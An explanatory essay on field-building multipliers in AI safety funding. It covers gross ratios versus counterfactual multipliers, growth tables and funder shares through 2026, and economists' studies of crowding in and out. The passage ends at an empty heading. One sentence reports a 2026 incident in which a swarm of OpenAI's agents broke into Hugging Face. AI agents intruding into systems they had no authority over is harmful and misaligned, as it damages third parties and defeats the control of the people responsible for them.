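# Field-building multipliers in AI safety and neighbouring causes: does early funding bring later funding?

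## What is a field-building multiplier?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research, such as work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and non-technical work on policy, forecasting and information security. The field is young and small. A few dozen people worked on it full time in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

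A field-building multiplier is the amount of later money or labour that each unit of early spending brings into a field. Funders of an area this size often hope their grants will have this effect as well as paying for the work itself. An early grant may attract researchers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and other funders who would otherwise have waited or never come. The multiplier is hard to measure, mostly because a field that grows after an early grant looks much the same whether or not the grant contributed to the growth.

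### Direct work and field-building

Direct work is the research, policy or engineering that a field exists to do. Field-building is spending meant to enlarge the field through things like courses, fellowships, conferences, student groups and new organisations. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, calls this capacity-building. Its standing call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers projects that help new people into the work, support those already in it, or add to the discussion of AI and its risks. An academic laboratory is unlikely to get general research support under that call, but it could get money for a training programme or a workshop.

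Coefficient Giving concedes that the line can be fuzzy. For example, a professor who does safety research also trains students, and a convincing paper shows outsiders that there is something to work on. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that credible direct work may be among the best ways to attract people to areas without a track record. He counted the reduction of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) among those areas. So an early research grant can have a multiplier too. If you divide a field's later growth by its training budget alone, you credit the training with any growth that came from the research.

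### The friend argument

Asya Bergal, who makes grants on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, gives the simplest argument for a multiplier in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). She compares spending a little time on direct work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of their life. The second option nearly doubles your lifetime contribution, because it adds the friend's career to your own.

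Suppose, for illustration, that a career lasts 40 years and that persuading a friend to join the field takes one of them. The total rises from 40 years of work to 39 + 40 = 79, a factor of 1.975. Success need not be likely, because raising the friend's chance of joining by 2.5 percentage points (one year in forty) is enough to break even.

Bergal says this depends on two premises. The first is how good your own direct work would have been. If the year you give up was worth ten ordinary ones, because you were close to an important result, the break-even point rises from 2.5 points to 25. The second is how easily you can persuade people of similar ability. Bergal thinks this is quite tractable and cites surveys of what people in the field say influenced them. For the comparison with direct work, she offers intuitions and says she has no rigorous method. There is some reason to expect persuasion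 to get harder as it goes on, which would make the multiplier on a first friend a poor guide to the tenth. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a retrospective on recruitment in effective altruism (the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and from which many AI safety workers came), reports that close friends are much easier to recruit than other friends, and that friends of friends are easier than people one step further removed. It says its author succeeded mainly with a few close friends from school and a local group, and that later efforts added less.

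The argument also depends on what the friend would have done otherwise. *The haste consideration* (Wage, 2012), an earlier version written for effective altruists in general, explicitly assumes that the recruit would not have done anything altruistic without the persuasion. Without that assumption, persuading a friend can achieve less than doing the work yourself. If your friend would have joined half a year later anyway, your year of persuading adds only half a year of work, when you could have done a full year yourself.

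Real careers seem to include both cases, judging by stories that Bergal collected. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker in AI governance, guesses that the people around her in Oxford who already took AI safety seriously sped her up by about six months, which led her to a summer fellowship. The founder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says it would definitely not exist without MATS, a research training programme he attended. Bergal acknowledges picking the stories, so they aren't evidence of how common each case is.

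### From friends to dollars

The same problem turns up when the unit is money. Let E be early spending and L the later spending by others. The gross ratio is

R = L / E

and anyone with a list of grants can work it out. It takes no view on why the later money came. For the funding multiplier one needs two figures for later spending: L1, with the early grant, and L0, without it. Then

M = (L1 − L0) / E.

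L0 is counterfactual because the early funder did make the grant, so the L in the accounts is L1. R exceeds M by L0 / E because R also counts the money that would have come anyway. M can be zero even in a field that grew a hundredfold, if the growth would have happened without the grant. It can also be negative, if other funders see the early grant, conclude that someone is already handling the problem and take their money elsewhere. Economists call this crowding out, and the opposite, in which one funder's spending raises that of others, crowding in.

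M leaves out the early dollar itself, so an M of 1 means that a dollar of early spending brought one further dollar from somebody else. "By others" also excludes the early funder's own later grants. If a foundation gives $5M in the first year and $50M in the eighth, the $50M doesn't count towards M, so the two grants don't show a multiplier of ten.

The talent multiplier is the equivalent for people, the number of researcher-years added to a field per unit of money or time spent on field-building. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, used a version of it in cost-effectiveness models it published in 2023. The models count years of research, weighted by the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of their topic. They subtract the number of weighted years expected without a programme from the number expected with it, then divide by the programme's cost in millions of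 dollars. The Center acknowledges as a limitation that this measure gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

The estimate depends mostly on that subtraction. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has a staff of seven. Over 7,000 people have come into contact with it, and close to a thousand of them now work full time in the field. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those thousand only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. Unlike the count of a thousand, the 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the estimate would fall to about ten careers, and at 50% it would rise to about five hundred. Converting careers into researcher-years also depends on how long people stay, which is unknown.

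### Acceleration and addition

Even when a grant did cause later spending, it may have brought forward growth that was coming anyway (acceleration), so that the field reaches each size sooner but ends up no larger. Or it may have added growth that would never otherwise have happened, which leaves the field larger for as long as the effect lasts.

Cotton-Barratt gives a neat formula for acceleration in a movement that will eventually level off:

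gain = (eventual size − current size) × time gained.

Moving the whole growth curve earlier by a day replaces one day at today's size with one more day at full size. In his example, a movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it a day ahead, which is worth 90,000 person-days, or about 250 years of one person's work, so each recruit is worth about 25 years. This figure depends heavily on the movement's eventual size. A recruit is worth 2.5 years if the movement will level off at 20,000, and 2,500 years if it will reach ten million.

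A change in a movement's eventual size can easily outweigh all this. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of the same size, on course for a million members, and a controversial stunt that brings in 300 people at once (a month's growth) but puts off 1% of everyone who might ever have joined. The stunt looks worthwhile at the movement's current size, where 1% is 100 people, but by twenty years after the movement levels off, it has prevented more than twice as much work as it added.

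Much of the enthusiasm for early recruitment came from treating growth as if it would never level off. Wage concluded that someone's next two years, well spent, could matter more than the rest of their life. In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, tested this sort of reasoning on a series of 23 yearly figures that starts 1, 2, 4, 7 and levels off at 50. Starting one year further along the series doubles the first figure but raises the total only from 884 to 933, or 5.5%. He also asked whether activists in a movement growing by 50% a year should have thought one year of work in 1975 worth more than 190,000 years of work in 2005, and hardly anyone would say they should.

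AI safety may be a partial exception, because there may be a deadline. Tomasik accepts that if artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) arrives and fixes the values that shape the future, the size of the field at that moment is what matters. A head start of a year or two would then matter a lot if the field were still growing steeply, but little if it had levelled off long before. The Center for AI Safety in effect assumes steep growth. In its models, it values research a year from now 20% below research today, because research topics often grow exponentially at first. By its reasoning, if mechanistic interpretability (the study of the inner workings of neural networks) had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. This discount is reasonable for a topic that is still growing steeply, but much less so for one near its maximum size.

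### What half a year is worth

Suppose a field's yearly spending grows exponentially from $2M to $100M over ten years. That is growth of about 48% a year, and total spending of about $251M. If a $5M grant at the very start brings the whole path forward by half a year, other funders start at $2.4M a year instead of $2M and end the decade at about $122M a year. Total later spending rises to $305M, so the grant has added about $54M. Dividing that by the $5M grant gives an M of about 11.

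R is 61 on the same figures. But R would have been 50 even if the grant had had no effect, because $251M was coming anyway. The table repeats the calculation for other shifts.

| Path brought forward by | Later spending over ten years | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $251M | 50 | 0 |
| one month | $259M | 52 | 1.7 |
| three months | $276M | 55 | 5.1 |
| six months | $305M | 61 | 11 |
| one year | $370M | 74 | 24 |

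R hardly moves across the first few rows, while M goes from nothing to a figure that would delight any foundation. For exponential growth at rate g and a shift of a years, M = R × (1 − e^(−ga)). With g at 0.39 and a at one half, the bracket is about 0.18, so the grant caused 18% of the later money. (If the $251M is instead what the accounts show *after* the grant, L0 is $206M, R is 50 and M is about 9.)

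An analyst can read R from the accounts and make a fair estimate of g from them, but nobody observes a. The shape of the curve doesn't help much either, because moving an exponential path forward in time is the same as multiplying it by a constant, which produces no kink in year four or year seven. The only visible trace would be a step of about $0.4M a year at the time of the grant, and a single new donor to the field could produce a step of the same size.

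The half-year lead also has to last. Cotton-Barratt's model, like the example, assumes that growth comes mainly from people already in the movement. He warns that an early push may do much less where growth is driven by outside events, such as the uptake of a new technology. 80,000 Hours attributes part of AI safety's growth to the rise of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, though it doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. Suppose that in the invented field an outside shock sets the level of spending from the third year on, whatever happened before. The same grant with the same half-year lead then adds about $1.3M. M is roughly 0.3, so the funder loses money on the multiplier even though the field still grows fiftyfold.

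The values of acceleration and addition diverge after the tenth year. If spending levels off at $100M, the half-year shift is worth about $49M by Cotton-Barratt's formula, for an M of about 10, and its value never rises further. A different $5M grant that raised the ceiling from $100M to $105M without speeding up growth would add $5M every year from then on. Its total would match the first grant's after about ten such years and continue to grow. An evaluator who counted only the first ten years would rank the two grants wrongly, unless a deadline of Tomasik's kind made year ten the right place to stop.

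To claim that early funding had a multiplier effect, one therefore has to show that later funding came, that the early funding caused it, and that the later funding was worth having. The later funding might have come anyway, perhaps half a year later, and a dollar may buy less in a crowded field than in an empty one.

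## How has spending on AI safety grown, and who came first?

Philanthropic spending on AI safety grew from a few million dollars a year in the mid-2010s to more than half a billion in 2025, and funders' expectations for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. One couple, Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook) and Cari Tuna, supplied much of both the early and the later funding, mostly through Coefficient Giving. A donor's own later gifts don't count towards the multiplier on their earlier ones.

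### The first donors

AI safety had researchers before it had much money. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, yet *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 dated events in the field's history, lists almost no grants before 2014. Jaan Tallinn, who made his money in technology, was one of the earliest donors. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-written reference page.

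In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter on AI research. Elon Musk gave the institute $10M that year, most of which paid for the field's first large round of research grants. The round totalled $7M for 37 projects, according to the *Longtermist Funders* page. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also contributed, but its share was small, since all its grants for technical safety in 2015 came to $1.19M.

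Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving and the field's largest funder, joined a round that Musk had mostly paid for. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* credits the Puerto Rico conference with bringing it in. On that reading, Musk's $10M could deserve some credit for every grant Coefficient has made since, and its giving in 2026 alone is about a hundred times as large. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his colleagues took up AI safety because a low probability of an enormous outcome justified the attention. If so, they might have entered the field without Musk or the conference, perhaps a little later.

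### The spending series

No single series runs from 2015 to 2026. The estimates below count different things, and the third column matters as much as the second.

| Year | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2M | Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety |
| 2017 | $9M | The whole field's spending, as the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated it |
| 2017 | $43M | Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety |
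| 2019 | $40M | Spending by effective altruists, as 80,000 Hours estimated it |
| 2021 | $82M | Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety |
| 2023 | $80M | AI safety grants by the three main philanthropic funds |
| 2024 | $168M | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $566M | Giving by eight philanthropic funders |
| 2026 | $1,852M | Expected giving by thirteen philanthropic funders |

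Spending appears to grow much more steeply if the series starts at $9M for 2017 rather than $43M. Open Philanthropy's $43M includes $30M for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Without that grant, $13M remains, which is still more than the supposed $9M total for the field. This is probably because funders record a multi-year grant in the year they make it, while the organisations spend it gradually.

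Giving by the main funds grew fairly slowly between 2014 and 2024, by an average of about $13M a year, with a dip after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable fund collapsed in 2022. Growth then sped up. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168M in 2024, $351M in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352M, slightly more than in all of 2025.

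Part of the jump between 2023 and 2024 comes from a change in sources. The estimates up to 2023 rely on public grant databases, and those leave a lot out. *Field Building Analysis*, another machine-written page, gives $110–130M for all philanthropic funding in 2024, which is less than Coefficient says it committed by itself. Some large grants never reach the public lists: Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) points out that Coefficient's database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160M to a new research organisation called Resolution. (Manifund is a funding platform that keeps a running digest of the field's donors.)

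Late reporting can even make growth look like decline. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, added up the grants of funders associated with effective altruism and at first found a steady fall since 2022. Jacco withdrew the finding after readers supplied missing sources and pointed to a sign that Open Philanthropy's database lacked as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Incomplete records can also make growth look larger than it is. Manifund's Trace database held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by 1 November. New grants can explain some of that rise, but Trace also grows as its compilers find old ones. Manifund warns that it guesses the totals of funders that publish none, and that it uses AI for most of the sorting by cause.

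### The number of people

In 2022, about 300 people worked in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work, based on a count of staff at each organisation. By September 2025, the figures were about 600 and 500. The total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year, though some of the increase may come from a fuller list of organisations. From 2010 to 2025, technical staff grew by about 21% a year.

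These counts cover people at organisations known for AI safety. They miss researchers in universities and companies who do similar work under another name, and there are probably many of them. They also include people at broad institutes who spend only part of their time on the subject. For example, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that about a quarter of the 25 people counted there did relevant work.

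For 2026, the only evidence of staff growth comes from individual organisations. BlueDot Impact, the course provider, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity, and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, planned to go from 15 researchers to more than 30. Coefficient's commitments nearly tripled in the same year, so it would be surprising if staff numbers across the field kept up. Coefficient also encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries, which may be sensible but raise the funding multiplier without adding researchers.

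### Who gives the money now

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists thirteen funders. Its 2025 figures are partly estimates, and its 2026 figures range from published decisions to hopes.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page since taken down |
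| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100M | A plan, with over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | Mostly estimates |
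| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

Coefficient's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, though the fall may turn out smaller. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130M of AI grants, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of them. Without the Foundation, Coefficient's share in 2026 is 62%. The 72% is probably a little high, because there is no separate 2025 figure for Astralis, which was already making grants.

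Coefficient's own figures are also hard to interpret. The $409M is the sum of two public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, while Coefficient's figure of $351M covers only some kinds of AI work. Coefficient has described the $1 billion as the expected total for AI and biosecurity together, but its September post gives more than $1 billion for AI alone, plus over $150M so far for biosecurity.

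Several rows overlap. Coefficient gave BlueDot, one of the smaller funders, $25.6M over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and put about $2M of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round for several donors. Moskovitz appears in three rows. He is funding $29M of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and pledged about $5M to Lightcone Commons. With those sums added to Coefficient's, money from him and Tuna comes to about 56% of the 2026 total. (Coefficient has other donors, so this is a slight overestimate.)

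Concentration of funding is harder to see from a grantee's list of donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters in 2025: Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies back. CSET began with a $55M grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019, so the five did not all decide independently to enter the field.

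### Governments and companies

Substantial public funding for AI safety began in 2023. In April, the British government announced £100M for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $20M for safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5M came from Open Philanthropy. A later British programme, the Alignment Project, has more than £27M from government, philanthropy and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its backers don't publish their individual contributions, so outsiders can't tell how much is public money.

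Philanthropy probably still provides much more money for AI safety than governments do, although *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government money overtook it around 2023. The paper's dataset includes about $309M of government money, with about $159M for the British institute, $74M for ARIA (a British research agency) and smaller sums for Canada, Australia and the National Science Foundation. The comparison with philanthropy is unsound because the dataset counts only grants with published amounts. It includes $335M from all sources between 2024 and the middle of 2026, whereas Coefficient says it committed $519M in 2024 and 2025 alone.

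Safety spending inside AI companies is the least certain figure. Multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover computing, offices and other costs, gives about $32M for 2023 across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller company, with a range of $19M to $54M. This estimate is now badly out of date and was probably too low even then, because large laboratories spend far more on computing than non-profits do. Companies can also drop commitments quickly. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of very capable AI, then disbanded the team after ten months.

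Company grants to outsiders are easier to count. The AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with just over $10M, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that one group of 11 projects received more than $5M of it. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing time worth $250M over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That would be one of the largest company contributions so far, though NVIDIA is giving its own product and set the valuation itself.

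### Where the later money came from

The rise in expected philanthropic giving between 2025 and 2026 is about $1,286M. Sorting Manifund's rows by donor divides it roughly as follows.

| Source of the later money | Rise | Share | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same donors giving more | $738M | 57% | Coefficient, Macroscopic, Lightcone Commons, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Donors who give through the field's advisers and pooled funds | $278M | 22% | Longview, Astralis, Tactical Opportunities Fund |
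| Wealth from AI companies | $250M | 19% | OpenAI Foundation |
| Newcomers with little visible link to earlier funders | $20M | 2% | Schmidt Sciences, GTR AI Safety Fund |

More than half of the rise came from people and funds already in the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a good example. Tallinn has paid for it since 2019, and its total nearly doubled in 2026, which looks like a sign of wider interest. But Tallinn's own contribution stayed at about $34M, and the increase came from Moskovitz, who joined the fund as a second donor. (Lightcone Commons is less clear, because it names only about $19M from established donors and funds out of the $45M it expects to grant. Moving the rest elsewhere would lower the 57% by two points.)

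Individual organisations show the same pattern. Open Philanthropy gave the research group Redwood $9.4M in 2021, $10.7M in 2022 and $5.3M in 2023. Smith reports that Redwood then received $36M from Coefficient, Open Philanthropy's new name, in November 2025. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70M over two years. Berger says that Redwood's work clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He may well be right about the organisation's existence, but nearly all of this later money came from the early funder, so it adds nothing to the funding multiplier on that funder's first grants.

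Donors who give through advisers are better candidates for a multiplier. Longview, founded in 2018, designs giving strategies for wealthy people and recommends grants to them. In 2025 it directed over $60M, more than double its 2024 total. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and spends it mainly on work in Asia and Europe. Coefficient's AI staff now also advise dozens of other funders, some with billions to give, according to their May 2026 hiring appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Without the field's earlier funders, these donors would have had fewer people to ask and fewer organisations to support, but it's harder to know whether they would have given less. Someone who comes to an adviser on AI safety has often already decided to spend money on it, so the advice changes where the money goes more than how much they give.

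The OpenAI Foundation's money comes from its large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs its programme on AI risks. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30M in 2017, and Manifund expects the Foundation to give the field $250M in 2026, more than eight times as much. But the Foundation's wealth owes far more to OpenAI's investors, who had put in more than $11 billion by the start of 2025, than to that grant. Donations from Anthropic's staff would be a similar case, though most of that money has yet to arrive.

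Newcomers account for very little of the spending, and some already had ties to the field. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has the founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund on the advisory board of its safety programme. The German investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50M over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026, had supported Apollo Research and other safety organisations since 2023. The Packard Foundation, a large American foundation with no evident ties to the field, is more clearly a newcomer. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings on AI risk between scientists from different countries.

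Packard isn't in Manifund's table, which suggests a flaw in how the table was compiled. People inside the field compiled it, and they are most likely to notice donors they already know. The true share of newcomers must be higher than 2%, but it would have to be many times higher for newcomers to displace the established donors.

About $625M of the rise, or nearly half, is Moskovitz and Tuna's own money. The remaining $660M or so is the most their early grants could have drawn in from others in 2026, based on figures that include plans and upper limits. The actual amount could be anywhere from most of that to almost none.

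### Other reasons for the growth

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the usual explanation for the field's growth, fits the timing of government involvement better than that of philanthropy. The British taskforce followed within five months and the first national safety institutes within a year. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts philanthropic grants for AI governance at $0.4M in 2018, $3.6M in 2021, $10.3M in 2022 and $18.4M in 2023, and presents the 46-fold rise as an explosion after ChatGPT. But grants had already risen 26-fold by the end of 2022, a month after the release, and rose only about 80% the following year.

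Rising AI capabilities better explain the latest surge, and the largest donor, Coefficient, gives this explanation itself. In its September post, Coefficient says that transformative AI (AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) may arrive within a few years, citing recent progress, AI systems that write software on their own and the fast-growing revenue of AI companies. Even without early grants, these developments would surely have interested some donors in AI safety. But those donors might have found fewer organisations ready to take their money. If so, early funding affected how quickly the field could grow more than how much people wanted to give.

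The wealth of AI companies creates new donors, such as the OpenAI Foundation, and also affects what other donors do before the new money arrives. Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly because it expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be large enough to use it well. If the wave arrives, Coefficient's large grants of 2026 will be followed by still larger sums from others. The expectation of those sums will have partly caused the grants, but a simple comparison of dates will make it look as though the grants caused the later funding.

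The AI incidents of 2026 are the easiest of these explanations to check. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Coefficient's record month came in August. But the May hiring appeal already included a forecast of about $1 billion in AI grants for 2026, so the attack cannot explain most of Coefficient's increase. The attack may have had more influence on other funders. Beckers launched his fund on 14 September, the data company Mercor announced $5M for safety research the next day, and NVIDIA made its promise a month later. Three announcements are too few to establish an effect, and Beckers had already been making grants for years.

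Timaeus, a small research group, is the clearest example of how little the order of events can prove. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents it as a success of early funding. Four donors on the platform gave it $143,000 in August 2023 to get started. It grew and later merged with Resolution, which received $160M from Coefficient in 2026, over 1,100 times the early funding. But Coefficient describes its grant as support for a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, an established safety researcher, and by then it was looking for ambitious projects on which to spend about $1 billion. The order of events can't show whether Timaeus made Resolution a stronger candidate or Irving would have received much the same sum without it.

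## Does one funder's money bring in other funders?

Economists have studied crowding in and crowding out mostly in charities and universities, which offer far more data than AI safety does. Their estimates of the multiplier range from about −1 to +3. Both extremes come from Canada. The lowest estimate is for private donors' response to government grants, and the highest is for their response to foundation grants.

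### Why other donors might give less

In the simplest theory, when one donor gives more, other donors give less by the same amount. The economists Warr and Roberts derived this result in the early 1980s for tax-funded government grants, and *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel 2009) gives a short version.

Suppose a donor cares about only two things, the money she has left to spend and the total that a charity receives. She has income y. The government takes a tax t from her and passes it to the charity, and she can add a gift g. If everyone else contributes A, she picks the g that maximises

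U(y − t − g, A + t + g).

The tax and the gift appear only as the sum t + g, so she cares only about the total, not how it is divided. If her preferred total is $1,000, she gives $1,000 when there is no tax and $700 when the tax is $300. The charity receives the same amount either way, so M is −1.

A foundation's grant doesn't come out of the second donor's pocket, which changes the answer. If the foundation gives E, she maximises U(y − g, E + g). Call the total G, so that g = G − E, and this becomes U(y + E − G, G). That is the choice of a donor with income y + E who decides the whole total herself. In effect the grant has made her richer by E, and she'll want only part of that gain to go to the charity. If she would spend a share m of each extra dollar there, the total rises by m for every dollar of the grant, so her own gift must change by m − 1:

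M = m − 1.

A hypothetical philanthropist has $20M a year to give away. She wants AI safety to receive half of the sum of her budget and what others give to the field. With no other funders, she gives it $10M. If a foundation then gives $4M, she wants the field to have half of $24M, so she gives $8M and sends the other $2M elsewhere. Her gift falls by $0.50 for each dollar the foundation gives, so M is −0.5. If she wanted the field to receive only a tenth of the sum, a foundation grant of $1M would cut her gift from $2M to $1.1M, and M would be −0.9.

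M is never positive in this theory. It can be zero, because a donor who gives nothing has nothing to cut. The first funder of an empty field therefore has less reason to worry about reducing other donations, although an early grant could still deter a donor who was about to enter.

### Why they might give more

The theory assumes that donors know how good the charity is. If they don't, a grant from someone better informed tells them something. In Heutel's model, the government learns a charity's quality and decides how much to give it, and private donors see the amount but not the quality. A larger grant then affects them in two ways. They want to give less because the charity needs them less, and they want to give more because they now think better of it. For a single donor responding to a foundation, the same reasoning gives

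M = (m − 1) + q × s,

where s is how much one more grant dollar raises her opinion of the charity, and q is how much more she gives when her opinion rises by one unit. Heutel shows that either effect can win. For the philanthropist who wants half of the money to go to AI safety, the signal has to be worth at least 50 cents per grant dollar before M rises above zero. The signal is worth nothing if the foundation gives the same amount to good and bad organisations alike, since s is then zero.

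Grants can also bring in money by covering a fixed cost. Suppose a laboratory needs $3M to open, and ten donors would each give up to $250,000 if they were sure it would open. Together they can raise only $2.5M, so none gives. If a foundation puts in $1M, the donors can cover the rest with $200,000 each, and M is 2. If the foundation pays the full $3M, the donors have no reason to give, and M is zero. Even after the $1M grant the plan could fail, because each donor still relies on most of the others. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, writes that fundraisers deal with this by following a common rule of thumb and collecting about 30% of the goal from a handful of large donors before they announce a campaign. He adds that the economists List and Lucking-Reiley confirmed the theory in a field experiment during a university's fundraising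 campaign.

Donors may also value the act of giving, which Andreoni calls a "warm glow". Someone who enjoys giving $1,000 won't cut the gift to $700 just because $300 has arrived from elsewhere. The warm glow weakens crowding out but can't turn it into crowding in, because it gives nobody a reason to give more when a grant arrives. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, object that the term is a catch-all for reputation, habit, duty and guilt, which another funder's money could affect in quite different ways.

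Some crowding in comes from the conditions attached to a grant. A funder may offer a matching grant, which pays out only if others contribute, or require changes that make the charity more attractive to donors.

### Charities that stop asking

A large grant gets a charity to its fundraising goal sooner, so the charity may stop asking other donors for money even if they are willing to give as much as before. According to Andreoni, most charities set a goal for the year and more or less stop fundraising when they reach it, although another dollar spent on fundraising would still bring in more than a dollar. Watchdog groups encourage this by rating charities on how little they spend on fundraising per dollar of contributions.

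Government grants seem to reduce donations mainly because charities that receive them do less fundraising. Andreoni and Abigail Payne analysed more than 8,000 American charities and found that private donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government grants. Reduced fundraising accounted for 70% of the loss, or about 53 cents. They then studied more than 13,000 Canadian charities over more than 15 years and found a loss of close to the full dollar, 64% of it explained by reduced fundraising. The Canadian records also separate direct gifts from money raised at events such as gala dinners. Direct gifts rose after a government grant, and the whole loss came from events, probably because charities held fewer of them and not because donors had lost interest.

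Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith found a different result for Britain's National Lottery. They followed more than 5,000 applications for large lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. A panel scored each application before choosing the winners, so the researchers could compare winning and losing charities with similar scores. Winning raised a charity's total income, with some evidence of crowding in, and the effect lasted well beyond the year of the award. It was strongest for charities with incomes below £1M. The difference from North America may be because applicants usually wanted the money for a distinct new activity. A grant for a new project doesn't help to pay for existing ones, so the charity still has to raise its usual budget.

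Heutel's own estimates also seem to contradict the American result. He used the tax returns of about 29,000 social-service charities from 1998 to 2003. Charities that are doing well tend to attract both grants and donations, so he used differences in state welfare payments to pick out grants that reflected a generous government. A dollar of grants raised donations by about 15 to 30 cents. The evidence is fairly weak, since most of the estimates are significant only at the 10% level and, by one standard test, welfare payments may predict grants too poorly for the method to be reliable.

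The two American results could both be right if a government grant makes donors more willing to give but leads charities to fundraise less. Heutel's calculation holds fundraising constant, so his gain of 15 to 30 cents is the response of donors to a charity that asks as hard as before. Andreoni and Payne's 75-cent loss includes the effect of reduced fundraising. A funder who wants to know M needs this total effect.

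Heutel also found that donors responded more to grants for young charities, which they presumably knew less about. In most of his estimates, a grant dollar to a brand-new charity drew in between 80 cents and $1.30 in donations. The effect shrank as charities aged, and at around 30 to 40 years grants began to crowd out donations. This pattern fits the signalling theory well, though it depends on the same weak method. He found no sign that donors responded to grants from earlier years, so his results give little support to the idea that a grant brings in other people's money several years later.

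*Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving?* is the study closest to a philanthropist's situation. It matches Canadian social welfare and community charities with the foundations that fund them, and finds that an additional dollar of foundation grants brings in three dollars of private giving on average. This is the most encouraging estimate for funders who hope early grants will attract other donors. But foundations look for promising charities, which attract donors anyway, so the estimate depends on how well the study separates the effect of the grants from the charities' existing appeal. It would be unwise to assume the same ratio in a funding plan on this evidence alone.

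These studies all measure the income of individual charities, but a field-building multiplier concerns the income of the whole field. If a donor reads that Coefficient Giving has backed one AI safety group and moves a $1M gift to it from another, the first group's accounts will show crowding in. But the second group has lost the same amount, so the field's total income hasn't changed and M is zero.

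### What the averages hide

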